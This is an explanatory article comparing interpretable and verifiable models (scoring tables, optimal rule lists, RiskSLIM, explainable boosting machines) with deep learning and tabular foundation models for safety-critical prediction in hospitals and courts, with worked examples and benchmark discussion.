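# Choosing simpler, verifiable methods over deep learning for safety-critical tasks

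## What counts as a simpler, verifiable method?

A task is safety-critical when a mistake can injure someone, send them to prison or ruin them financially. Hospitals, courts, banks and aircraft makers all use software for parts of such tasks. The people who build that software can use deep learning, which trains a neural network of many layers on a large body of data, or an older, simpler method such as a scoring table, a regression, a list of rules or a hand-written control program. The simpler methods are usually easier to read and check. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy these methods lose, if any, and about how much accuracy is worth giving up for software that is easier to check.

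Take a hospital ward. Nurses measure each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature at intervals, and the hospital needs to know whom to see first. One way to rank the patients is a scoring table of ten lines or fewer. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the seven-line table that England's National Health Service recommends for adults. Six measurements earn 0 to 3 points each, depending on how far they lie from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A nurse can do the sum on paper, as for this invented patient:

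| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor. At 7 or more, the Royal College of Physicians recommends an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

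The hospital could install a neural network instead. DeepCARS, which South Korea's drug safety ministry approved as a medical device in 2021, computes one risk score from blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, the patient's age and the time of each reading. Nobody could do this calculation on paper. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* describes a university hospital where a score above 91 sends a text message to the patient's doctor and to the nurses' station. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepCARS with the older scoring tables on the general wards of four Korean hospitals. A middle option, eCARTv5, uses boosted trees and data from several hundred thousand past admissions to do much the same job, and is the subject of *Multicenter Development and Prospective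 Validation of eCARTv5*.

### How the main kinds of model turn inputs into predictions

All these tools work on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a word means roughly the same thing from one document to the next, but the meaning of a number depends on the table. The number 7 may be a blood pH in one table and a count of missed loan payments in another.

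*Logistic regression* multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum *s* through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of −2 gives about 12%. The weights can be interpreted directly because raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, as *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* explains. A weight of 0.7 means that one more unit of that input roughly doubles the odds.

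A scoring table can be a logistic regression with whole-number weights. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to build such tables from the records of about 30,000 intensive care patients. One table has ten rows, including age, urine output and lowest blood pressure, and converts the total score into a risk of dying in hospital. A lowest systolic pressure of 59 or less adds 7 points, and one above 79 adds none. The conversion follows the S-curve, so eleven extra points raise the risk from 4.6% to 16.2% at the low end of the scale, from 50% to 80% in the middle, and from 91.7% to 97.8% near the top.

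A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is the systolic pressure below 90? is the patient over 65?) that ends in a prediction. A rule list is a decision tree in which one answer to each question leads directly to a prediction.

*Boosted trees* add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Training fits the first tree to the data and each later tree to the errors that remain.

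A *neural network* passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer turns the result into a probability. A network with a single unit and the S-shaped curve is a logistic regression. With more layers, blood pressure no longer has a single weight, because its effect passes through many units and mixes there with the effects of the other inputs.

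The newest kind, the *tabular foundation model*, is a neural network that makes predictions on a new table without being trained on it. Hollmann and colleagues trained theirs, TabPFN, on around 100 million artificial tables. A program generated each table from a random web of causes and effects and hid some of the answers, and the network learned to fill them in. A hospital would give the trained network the rows of past patients, with their outcomes, and the row of a new patient, and get back a probability in one pass. This shifts computation from training to use, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that part of it grows with the square of the number of rows. These models have recently displaced boosted trees at the top of predictive benchmarks, according to Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) in *TabICLv2*. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding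 the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, think that the models mostly find similar rows and combine their answers, but add that the mechanics have had relatively little study.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Two measures of accuracy recur in comparisons of these models. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Suppose a model assigns risks of 60% and 30% to two patients who later deteriorate, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three who stay well. These patients form six pairs of one who deteriorated and one who stayed well. The one who deteriorated had the higher risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

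A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in every 100 should deteriorate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, using the example of dividing every predicted risk by 100. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the patient at 60% is now at 0.6%, and a doctor who trusted the figures would leave all five patients alone.

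Milder versions of this happen in practice. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, but it underestimated their risk overall. Its estimates added up to about 353 malignant tumours, and 434 of the women had one, which is 23% more. Advanced surgery is commonly recommended when the risk is 10% or higher, so a model that underestimates risk will put some women below that threshold when their actual risk is above it.

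NEWS2 only ranks patients by risk. Its AUROC can be computed from the total scores, but its calibration cannot be assessed until someone assigns a probability to each total.

### Simple, interpretable, verifiable, narrow

People who prefer NEWS2 to DeepCARS might call NEWS2 simple, interpretable, verifiable or narrow. All four words fit, so it is easy to treat them as synonyms.

A model is *simple* if it has few parts, which can be counted. The largest scoring tables of Zhu and colleagues have at most 82 parameters, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, has about a million. A method that textbooks call simple can still produce a large model. The ordinary logistic regression they fitted for comparison had around a thousand parameters, about as many as the boosted trees.

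A method is *interpretable* if a person can follow its full calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that no single definition suits every field, though a small number of terms is often a useful measure for data in tables. The opposite is a black box, which Rudin says can be either a model too complicated for anyone to follow or one that its owner keeps secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest. It takes more than 130 inputs, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published the formula.

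Small models can also mislead a reader. Suppose a decision tree first splits on whether a patient is over 65, then on both branches raises an alarm if the pulse exceeds 130. One path to the alarm is "over 65, pulse above 130", even though age makes no difference to the result. *No silver bullet* argues that paths in decision trees and rule lists can contain any number of these redundant conditions, and that people need an algorithm to remove them.

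A model is *verifiable* if someone can show, by proof or exhaustive check, that it meets a stated requirement on every allowed input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the standard form of such a requirement as a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. A verification tool either proves the requirement, produces a counterexample or runs out of time. For NEWS2 the proof can be very short. One requirement might be that any newly confused patient who needs oxygen reaches the urgent threshold of 5. This always holds, because confusion scores 3, oxygen scores 2, and no line of the table subtracts points. A computer could also check every case, since the bands of the standard chart allow only 12,000 combinations. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification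 of neural networks an open problem.

An interpretable model can still be wrong. The ten-row table of Zhu and colleagues gives patients in the deepest coma a lower risk than patients in a slightly lighter one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of such patients in the data. They could see the fault by reading the row, and they could remove it by requiring the points to move in only one direction as the coma deepens.

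A *narrow* system does one task. NEWS2 scores acute illness in patients aged 16 and over, and the Royal College advises against using it for children or in pregnancy. DeepCARS is also narrow, though far from simple. TabPFN is broad because the same network can predict tumours from one table and loan defaults from another.

A classical method, meaning one that involves no deep learning, can still be hard to follow. To follow one prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, a person would have to trace a patient through every tree and add up 1,000 numbers, so *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* classes such ensembles as black boxes alongside deep learning.

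The reverse case comes from control engineering. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark in which a neural network steers a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The task is to prove that the drone is stable throughout a given region. The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If it falls at every step, the drone must settle. Such a proof covers every starting state in the region, but an engineer who has it may still not know why the weights produce one rotor command rather than another. The proof applies only to the simulation, because the benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a second neural network that approximates it.

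### Three comparisons and one dispute

Arguments for simpler methods therefore draw on three different comparisons. One is between classical methods and deep learning. If boosted trees beat a neural network on a benchmark, that supports classical methods but not readable models, since people can't follow either model. Some products use both kinds of method. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* evaluates DeepiCARS, an intensive care system that combines a neural network with boosted trees.

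Another comparison is between interpretable models and black boxes. Zhu and colleagues compare a scoring table with a random forest. Both are classical models, so a hospital can't learn anything about deep learning from the result.

The last comparison is between proof and testing. A test covers only a sample of cases, while a proof covers every allowed input. But even for the simplest table, we can't prove everything by arithmetic. We can prove that a confused patient on oxygen scores at least 5, but we need data on real patients to establish that a score of 5 means danger. The three comparisons are probably easy to confuse because a hospital that moves from DeepCARS to NEWS2 changes sides in all of them at once.

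The best-known dispute is about interpretability. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, and that on tables with meaningful columns they can often do so without a significant loss of accuracy. The opposing view, which *The Allure of Simplicity* summarises as "accuracy trumps explainability", is that doctors should hold a model to the same standard of evidence as any other medical intervention. *Stop comparing spells* gives an invented example in which a readable model with five variables catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one with hundreds of variables catches 85%. The article replies that such gaps often arise because too little work went into the readable model. Someone who puts accuracy first would still use the opaque model until that work is done.

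## How are accurate interpretable models built?

For a long time, people built interpretable models with shortcuts, such as growing a decision tree one question at a time or fitting a regression and rounding its weights. The resulting models were often longer or less accurate than necessary, which helped give interpretable models a bad reputation. Rudin doubts that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 is a fair test of interpretable models.

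Newer algorithms search for the best small model directly, and some can prove that they have found it. Another approach allows a large model but builds it from parts that can each be plotted as a curve.

### Rule lists and trees

The standard decision tree algorithms, CART and C4.5, are greedy. They choose the yes-no question that best separates the training cases, split the cases by the answer, and repeat this within each group, without revisiting earlier choices. Suppose two medicines cancel out each other's side effects, so that patients who take exactly one of them fall ill and patients who take both or neither stay well. If half the patients take each medicine, independently of the other, then half of those on medicine A fall ill, and so do half of those not on it. The same is true of medicine B. A question about either medicine alone therefore looks useless, and a greedy algorithm may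 never choose one, although a tree that asks about both would make no mistakes.

Greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate, according to Rudin. And when a greedy tree predicts badly, the builder can't tell whether the search was poor or no small tree fits the data.

CORELS, the algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) present in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, removes this doubt for rule lists. It finds the list with the lowest possible cost, where

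cost = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in a list. With λ = 0.01, a new rule is worth adding only if it corrects errors on at least 1% of all training cases. If a list misclassifies 33% of 6,907 people, or about 2,280, a new rule must correct about 69 of these errors, or 3%.

The 6,907 people are defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues turned their age, sex and criminal record into about 122 candidate conditions, each with at most two parts, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Order matters in a rule list, so 122 conditions give about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. The penalty λ for each rule limits how long the best list can be. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone takes no rules and is wrong at most half the time,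 so its error rate plus penalties total at most 0.5. At λ = 0.01, a list of more than 50 rules would have a higher total even if it made no errors.

There are still far too many lists to check one by one, but CORELS can discard most of them without checking them. It builds each list from the top. If an early rule misclassifies someone, no later rule can correct the mistake, because the person never reaches the later rules. The errors so far, plus λ for each rule so far, are therefore a lower bound on the objective value of every list that starts the same way.

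Suppose the best complete list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases. Its objective value, which CORELS minimizes, is the error rate plus 0.01 per rule, or 0.36. CORELS then evaluates a two-rule start that already misclassifies 35% of cases. Any list with this start has a value of at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, which is worse than 0.36, so CORELS drops all 120 lists with one more rule, all 14,280 with two more, and all longer ones. It would also drop the continuations of a start with a lower bound of 0.355, because one more rule raises the bound to at least 0.365.

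Several other checks shrink the search further:

- Each rule must classify correctly at least a share λ of the training cases, or it cannot pay for itself.
- Two starts with the same conditions in a different order catch the same people, so CORELS keeps only the order with fewer mistakes. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this check.
- Some people have identical records but different outcomes. Every list must be wrong about the smaller group, so CORELS can add those errors to the floor in advance.

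The search ends when CORELS has examined or ruled out every possible list. The best list found is then the optimum, and the completed search is the proof. On the Florida data this took less than a minute, Rudin reports. One of the resulting lists is short enough to memorise:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
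3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

Dana, an invented defendant, is a woman of 22 with two prior offences. Rule 1 does not apply to her, but rule 2 does, so the list predicts an arrest. Luis, also invented, is 45 and has three prior offences. He is too old for rules 1 and 2, and rule 3 requires more than three prior offences, so the list predicts no arrest.

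Readers can also see that the list, oddly, predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences but predicts an arrest once she turns 21. The data probably contain too few women like her to justify a separate rule. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on these records.

The proof shows only that the list is the best for these training cases, this λ and this set of candidate conditions. It does not cover new defendants. To see how much the list depends on the sample, Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times at λ = 0.005, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Seven runs produced much the same three-rule list. The other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. With a smaller λ, the lists were longer and varied more.

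Exact search also may not make predictions much better. CORELS predicted new cases about as well as CART and C4.5, or better, and Rudin cites reports that one company's optimised trees often did no better than CART. The clearer gains are shorter models and knowing whether a short list can predict well. If the best possible short list predicts badly, the builder needs a longer list, different inputs or another kind of model.

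Search time depends much more on the number of conditions than on the number of rows. CORELS handled training sets of 566,839 rows from police stops in New York, but with only 28 conditions. The largest set of conditions for the Florida data had about 189. Later algorithms extend the idea from lists to full trees, including the one in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020). *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the bottom. It runs orders of magnitude faster than a full search and loses very little accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the tree is optimal.

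### Scoring tables

Many scoring tables come from a panel of experts. CHADS₂, which estimates the yearly risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces a table that converts 4 points to a yearly risk of 8.5%.

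Other scoring tables are made by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, which can make them much less accurate. Suppose a regression gives one risk factor a weight of 1.2 and four others 0.4 each. Rounding turns these into 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. In the regression, a patient with only the four smaller factors has about five times the odds of a patient with none (e^1.6 ≈ 5), but both patients score zero in the rounded table.

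Many builders multiply the weights before rounding them so that the small ones don't round to zero. Here, multiplying by about 4.2 gives 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which keeps every factor in the table. But the four smaller factors now add 8 points between them. If the total goes into the S-shaped curve without being scaled back down, those 8 points raise the odds about 3,000-fold instead of fivefold.

Ustun and Rudin avoid rounding altogether. Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches among tables whose points are already whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5, and looks for the lowest value of

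average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) + C × number of inputs used.

Here *s* is a person's total score, including a fixed starting value, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The logarithm measures how badly the table's probability fitted the outcome. For a predicted risk of 90%, the loss is 0.11 if the event happened and 2.30 if it did not. Confident mistakes produce large losses, which pushes the table towards well-calibrated risks. The constant C works like λ and sets the penalty for each additional input.

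A user of such a table calculates the risk by adding the points to the starting value and applying the S-curve to the sum. With a starting value of −4 and 3 points, the sum is −1 and the risk is 1/(1 + e) = 27%. A fourth point would raise the risk to 50%.

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several kinds of rounding on six datasets. Results for two of them are below. The task in one was to predict whether an American earned over $50,000, and in the other whether a released prisoner was arrested again. Each scoring table could use at most five inputs. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

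| How the points were chosen | Income: AUROC | Income: calibration error | Rearrest: AUROC | Rearrest: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the weights | 0.787 | 10.5% | 0.555 | 7.3% |
| Multiply, then round | 0.813 | 19.5% | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| Give every input +1 or −1 | 0.814 | 25.4% | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust each, keep the best | 0.854 | 3.1% | 0.676 | 1.4% |
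| RiskSLIM | 0.854 | 2.6% | 0.699 | 2.4% |

Simple rounding did worst at ranking people. For rearrest, it left only one input in the final table, and its AUROC was close to that of random guessing. Scoring with points of +1 and −1 ranked released prisoners almost as well as RiskSLIM did, but its predicted risks were off by 22 percentage points on average.

The fourth row is a reason for some caution about exact optimisation. That method combined rounding with heavy computation and came close to RiskSLIM on both datasets, with no proof that its scoring table was optimal. So a good part of the improvement comes from checking the loss while choosing the points, which the older shortcuts did not do.

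RiskSLIM's search works because the loss is bowl-shaped when plotted against the points in the table. A plane that touches the bowl at one place lies below it everywhere else, so a collection of planes gives an underestimate of the loss that is quick to compute. The algorithm finds the table that minimizes this underestimate, computes the true loss there, adds a plane that touches the bowl at that place, and repeats. The minimum of the underestimate is a lower bound on the loss of every possible table, and the lowest true loss found so far is an upper bound on the optimal loss. When the two bounds meet, the best table found so far is optimal.

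A standard cutting-plane method has to solve an optimization problem over whole-number points in each round, and these problems get harder as cuts accumulate. On artificial data with 50,000 rows and 20 inputs, it stalled in round 86 and still had a poor scoring table after six hours. RiskSLIM solves easier problems that allow fractional points. When a solution gives a fractional value for a point, RiskSLIM splits the range of possible values in two, and it adds a cut only when all the points are whole numbers. On the same data, it came within 10% of the lowest possible objective value in 9 minutes and reached the optimum in just under four hours.

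The algorithm reads the training data only when it adds a cutting plane, so the time for this step grows in proportion to the number of rows. The number and type of inputs matter more than the number of rows. In the comparison of six datasets, with a 20-minute limit, RiskSLIM proved its five-input table optimal on two, which had 961 and 8,124 rows. On the other four, a gap of 3.5% to 27.8% remained between the lower and upper bounds. The largest gap was for a dataset of only 4,601 e-mails, with 57 inputs, many of them continuous.

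A builder can also write requirements into the search. The table might have to use at most five inputs, or assign a risk of at least 90% to patients with a certain combination of symptoms. Once RiskSLIM has proved which tables are best with and without a requirement, the builder can compare them to see how much the requirement reduces accuracy on the training data. Rudin writes that a doctor who worked with her group had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before he turned to RiskSLIM.

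Faster successors do not prove that their solutions are optimal. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) first looks for good fractional weights that use few inputs. It then scales these weights by many different multipliers, rounds them to whole numbers, and keeps the version whose rounding adds the least loss. The conversion from points to risk accounts for the multiplier, so one point no longer has to multiply the odds by 2.7. Zhu and colleagues used an extension of this algorithm to build their intensive care tables.

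### Explainable boosting machines

A table with five inputs has to treat everyone over 75 alike, or spend another row on people over 85. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) can follow the risk across the whole range of ages. Microsoft Research developed it from a family of statistical models that dates from the 1980s, and Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe how it works in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. For a yes-no outcome, the formula is

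log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each input has its own curve, *f*, which can take any shape, and β₀ is a starting value. In an invented example, the starting value is −2.0. The age curve adds 0.8 for a patient aged 70, the pulse curve adds 0.5 at 112 beats a minute, and the temperature curve subtracts 0.1. A joint term for age and pulse adds 0.2. The sum is −0.6, which the S-curve converts to a risk of 35%. A doctor can see all the contributions and check the addition.

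An EBM learns its curves by boosting, but each tree in the main stage may use only one input. In ordinary boosted trees, a single tree can split on age and then on pulse, which mixes the effects of the inputs. The EBM training program fits a shallow tree on age to the current model's errors and adds it to the age curve. It then fits a tree on pulse to the remaining errors, then one on temperature, and returns to age after the last input. Cycling through the inputs helps when two of them rise and fall together, because neither curve can absorb all of their shared effect before the other is fitted.

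A shallow tree that splits only on age is a step function with a few steps, and the sum of many such trees is a step function with finer steps, which the program stores as a lookup table. The program also looks for pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. It adds a term for each of the strongest pairs, and a person can view each term as a heat map. Finally, it repeats the training on different subsamples and averages the curves, which removes some of the bumps due to chance.

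The restriction seems to have little effect on accuracy. On the income, heart disease and card fraud benchmarks that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, the EBM matched or beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method. But the EBM is harder to read than a scoring table, because checking the whole model means looking at a curve for every input as well as the heat maps.

The best-known argument for building accurate interpretable models comes from a study of pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-learning program trained on the same records produced a rule that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma.

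The pattern was real because the hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra attention brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive. The researchers had to assume that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

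In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the pneumonia records and fitted an additive model of the kind that became the EBM. The asthma effect appeared again, now as a separate, visible term with a negative value. Doctors could then set the term to zero or redraw it. For example, if the term contributes −0.4 to a patient's total of −1.5, setting it to zero raises the total to −1.1 and the predicted risk from 18% to 25%. Predictions for patients without asthma do not change.

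Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because other columns correlated with asthma could pick up the same effect. The edited value is still a judgement, since records of patients who got intensive care cannot show how they would have fared at home. Someone also has to look at the curve and know enough medicine to find it strange.

The terms also show how much a model relies on a sensitive input. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict income and found that sex was its fourth most important input. They then chose new training settings with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex fell to tenth place, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.93. The drop in rank doesn't by itself show that the model treats men and women equally, because marital status and occupation can carry much of the same information as sex.

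### Neural networks with readable parts

Some researchers have also tried to make neural networks for tabular data interpretable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) introduces a method that starts with an ordinary network. A second network then breaks the first one's last hidden layer into many separate features, ideally with only a few active for any one case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A rule-learning program searches for a rule that describes the training cases in which a feature is strongly active. For one feature in a dataset on income, it found "not married, aged 34 or under, and below a certain level of education".

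XNNTab predicted better than a single decision tree on all seven test datasets, and matched or beat logistic regression on each. On a dataset of hand gestures, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.634, almost equal to XGBoost's 0.638, while a decision tree scored 0.448. On a large forestry dataset, it scored 0.878, clearly below XGBoost's 0.942.

Elhadri and colleagues overstate the model's interpretability when they call it fully interpretable. The network computes the features, and the rules are added afterwards to describe them. The rule about unmarried people under 35 covers only 56% of the cases it is meant to describe, and some features have no rule at all. For the forestry data, a prediction involves 115 active features on average.

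Tabular foundation models are harder to make interpretable because the network reads the whole training table each time it makes a prediction. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer of one such model, TabICL, with a weighted average of the training labels. If the weights on past patients who died add up to 0.3, the predicted risk of death is 30%. A doctor could check whether the past patients with the largest weights resemble the new one.

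On 55 datasets, the most accurate version got 82.9% of cases right, against 83.3% for TabICL at full strength. But its weights were spread over many training rows, roughly equivalent to averaging nearly 29% of them equally. With 10,000 past patients, that means about 2,900 records to look through. Using only the five nearest rows avoids this but lowers accuracy to 81.3%. In either case, the network still determines which patients count as similar, without an explanation.

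A local-linear design shows the effect of each input instead. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) propose one called TICL³ in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. TICL³ first fits one linear model to the predictions that a foundation model, TabICLv2, makes across the whole table. For each new patient, TabICLv2 then selects the 400 most similar training rows, and a second linear model corrects the first model's errors on those rows. The two models add up to a single set of weights for that patient, which produces the prediction.

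Over 386 evaluations, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. It was 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate than an EBM, depending on the collection of datasets. But Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training set to 1,600 rows. Foundation models help most on small tables, so TICL³'s lead over EBMs might shrink on larger ones.

The weights describe TICL³'s own calculation exactly, but they aren't necessarily the best guide to what drives the outcome. They don't show why TabICLv2 picked those 400 rows, and an input with a weight of zero can still have influenced the choice. A small change in a patient's readings can bring in different rows and alter the explanation abruptly. Eisenberg and colleagues also tested the weights on four artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs determined the answer. The weights identified those inputs with an average F1 score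 of 0.54, while LIME, a common post-hoc method, averaged about 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2.

Some versions are additive. ShapPFN predicts by summing one contribution per input, but a large network computes each contribution, so Eisenberg and colleagues do not count it as having an explicit rule. GAMformer, which Miftachov and colleagues describe, is closer to an EBM. Its network processes the training table once and produces a curve for each input.

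For a hospital, this difference may matter more than a point of accuracy. Doctors can review a set of curves before the model is used on any patient and correct the one for asthma. TICL³ fits a new linear model for every patient, so they would have to catch the same mistake one patient at a time.

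## Do neural networks now beat classical methods on tabular benchmarks?

For years the standard advice for tabular data was to use boosted trees. Much of the support came from *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022), which compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 medium-sized datasets. The trees did better because real tables often contain irregular relationships and many uninformative columns. The chance of a loan default, for example, may jump at an income threshold. A tree can split exactly there, while a neural network tends to draw a smooth curve through the jump. A tree can also ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, but a neural network starts by mixing every column into its sums and has to learn which ones to cancel.

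McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) reported in *When do neural nets outperform boosted trees on tabular data?* that on many datasets the difference in performance between neural networks and boosted trees was negligible, or mattered less than light tuning of the boosted trees.

Both papers are now out of date. By 2025, neural networks trained from scratch on each table had matched boosted trees. By autumn 2026, tabular foundation models led tuned boosted trees by a wide margin on the main public leaderboards. A hospital that wants a model its doctors can interpret also needs to know how far EBMs and regressions trail the leading models, which the leaderboards only partly show.

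### How a foundation model predicts on a new table

Most of TabPFN's successors also learn from artificial tables. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from a company that offers such models, describes the steps:

1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It computes each variable from its causes with a random function, which may be a straight line, a smooth curve or a series of steps.
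2. It picks some variables as columns and one as the answer. In half of the tables it also blanks out cells, so that the network learns to cope with missing values.
3. It discards any table whose columns do not predict the answer.
4. It gives the network some rows with answers and some without. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log(q), where q is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. This is the same logarithmic loss that RiskSLIM uses.

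Nobody tells the network which process produced a given table. The best it can do is to average over every process that could have produced the labelled rows, with more weight on the likelier ones:

P(answer | new row, labelled rows) = sum over processes of P(answer | new row, process) × P(process | labelled rows).

Suppose the program could generate only two processes, equally often. A patient's risk depends on pulse in one and on age in the other. If a hospital's labelled rows are four times as probable under the pulse process, that process gets a weight of 0.8 and the age process gets 0.2. A young patient with a racing pulse might have a risk of 70% under the pulse process and 20% under the age process. The prediction is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. With a realistic variety of processes, nobody can compute this sum, so the network learns to approximate it.

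After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. When the hospital supplies its own table, Seldon passes information down the columns and across the rows, and condenses each row into a list of numbers. It then compares each new patient's list with the labelled patients' lists and turns the comparison into a probability. It never compares new patients with one another, so a patient's predicted risk does not depend on who else is in the batch. In practice, the "one pass" is an average of four or eight passes, each with the columns in a different order and the numbers rescaled differently.

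A model trained on artificial tables works well only if the real table resembles them. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the artificial tables matter by retraining an existing model, TabICLv2, on an improved set without changing the model's design. Judging by leaderboard ratings, the retrained model would beat the original in about 79% of comparisons when predicting a number, but in only 52% when predicting a category.

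Some leading models also miss simple patterns. Neuralk-AI built a test with eight yes-no columns in which the answer depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. With random errors added to 5% of the labels, the best possible accuracy was 95.4%. Three of the ten foundation models reached it, two of them Neuralk-AI's own, and another came close. Kumo-Tabular, which leads several of the leaderboards below, got 67.4%, and the remaining five got between 51% and 63%. Real data rarely contain a pattern like this, so the result matters mainly because it shows that a high average rating can hide such a gap.

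Discarding unpredictable tables in step 3 could matter more for high-stakes work. Cheng and colleagues filter their artificial tables similarly, and warn that this may weaken the model on noisy data with a faint signal. They believe many real datasets are like this, but have not measured the effect. Rearrest, for example, is an outcome that even good models predict poorly.

### TabArena and its ratings

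The most widely used leaderboard is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand, and the team kept 51. Many of the others were duplicates, images converted into tables, or the output of formulas. The team kept only about a quarter of the datasets from the 2022 study by Grinsztajn and colleagues and about 7% of those from McElfresh and colleagues.

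TabArena tests most methods in three versions. The default version uses standard settings. For the tuned version, TabArena tries 200 random alternatives and keeps the settings that do best on a held-out part of the training data. The tuned and ensembled version is a weighted mix of models with different settings, and it is usually the most accurate.

TabArena rates the entries with Elo scores, a system from chess. Any two entries play a match on each dataset, and the one with the smaller error wins. The ratings then give the chance that entry A beats entry B:

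P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

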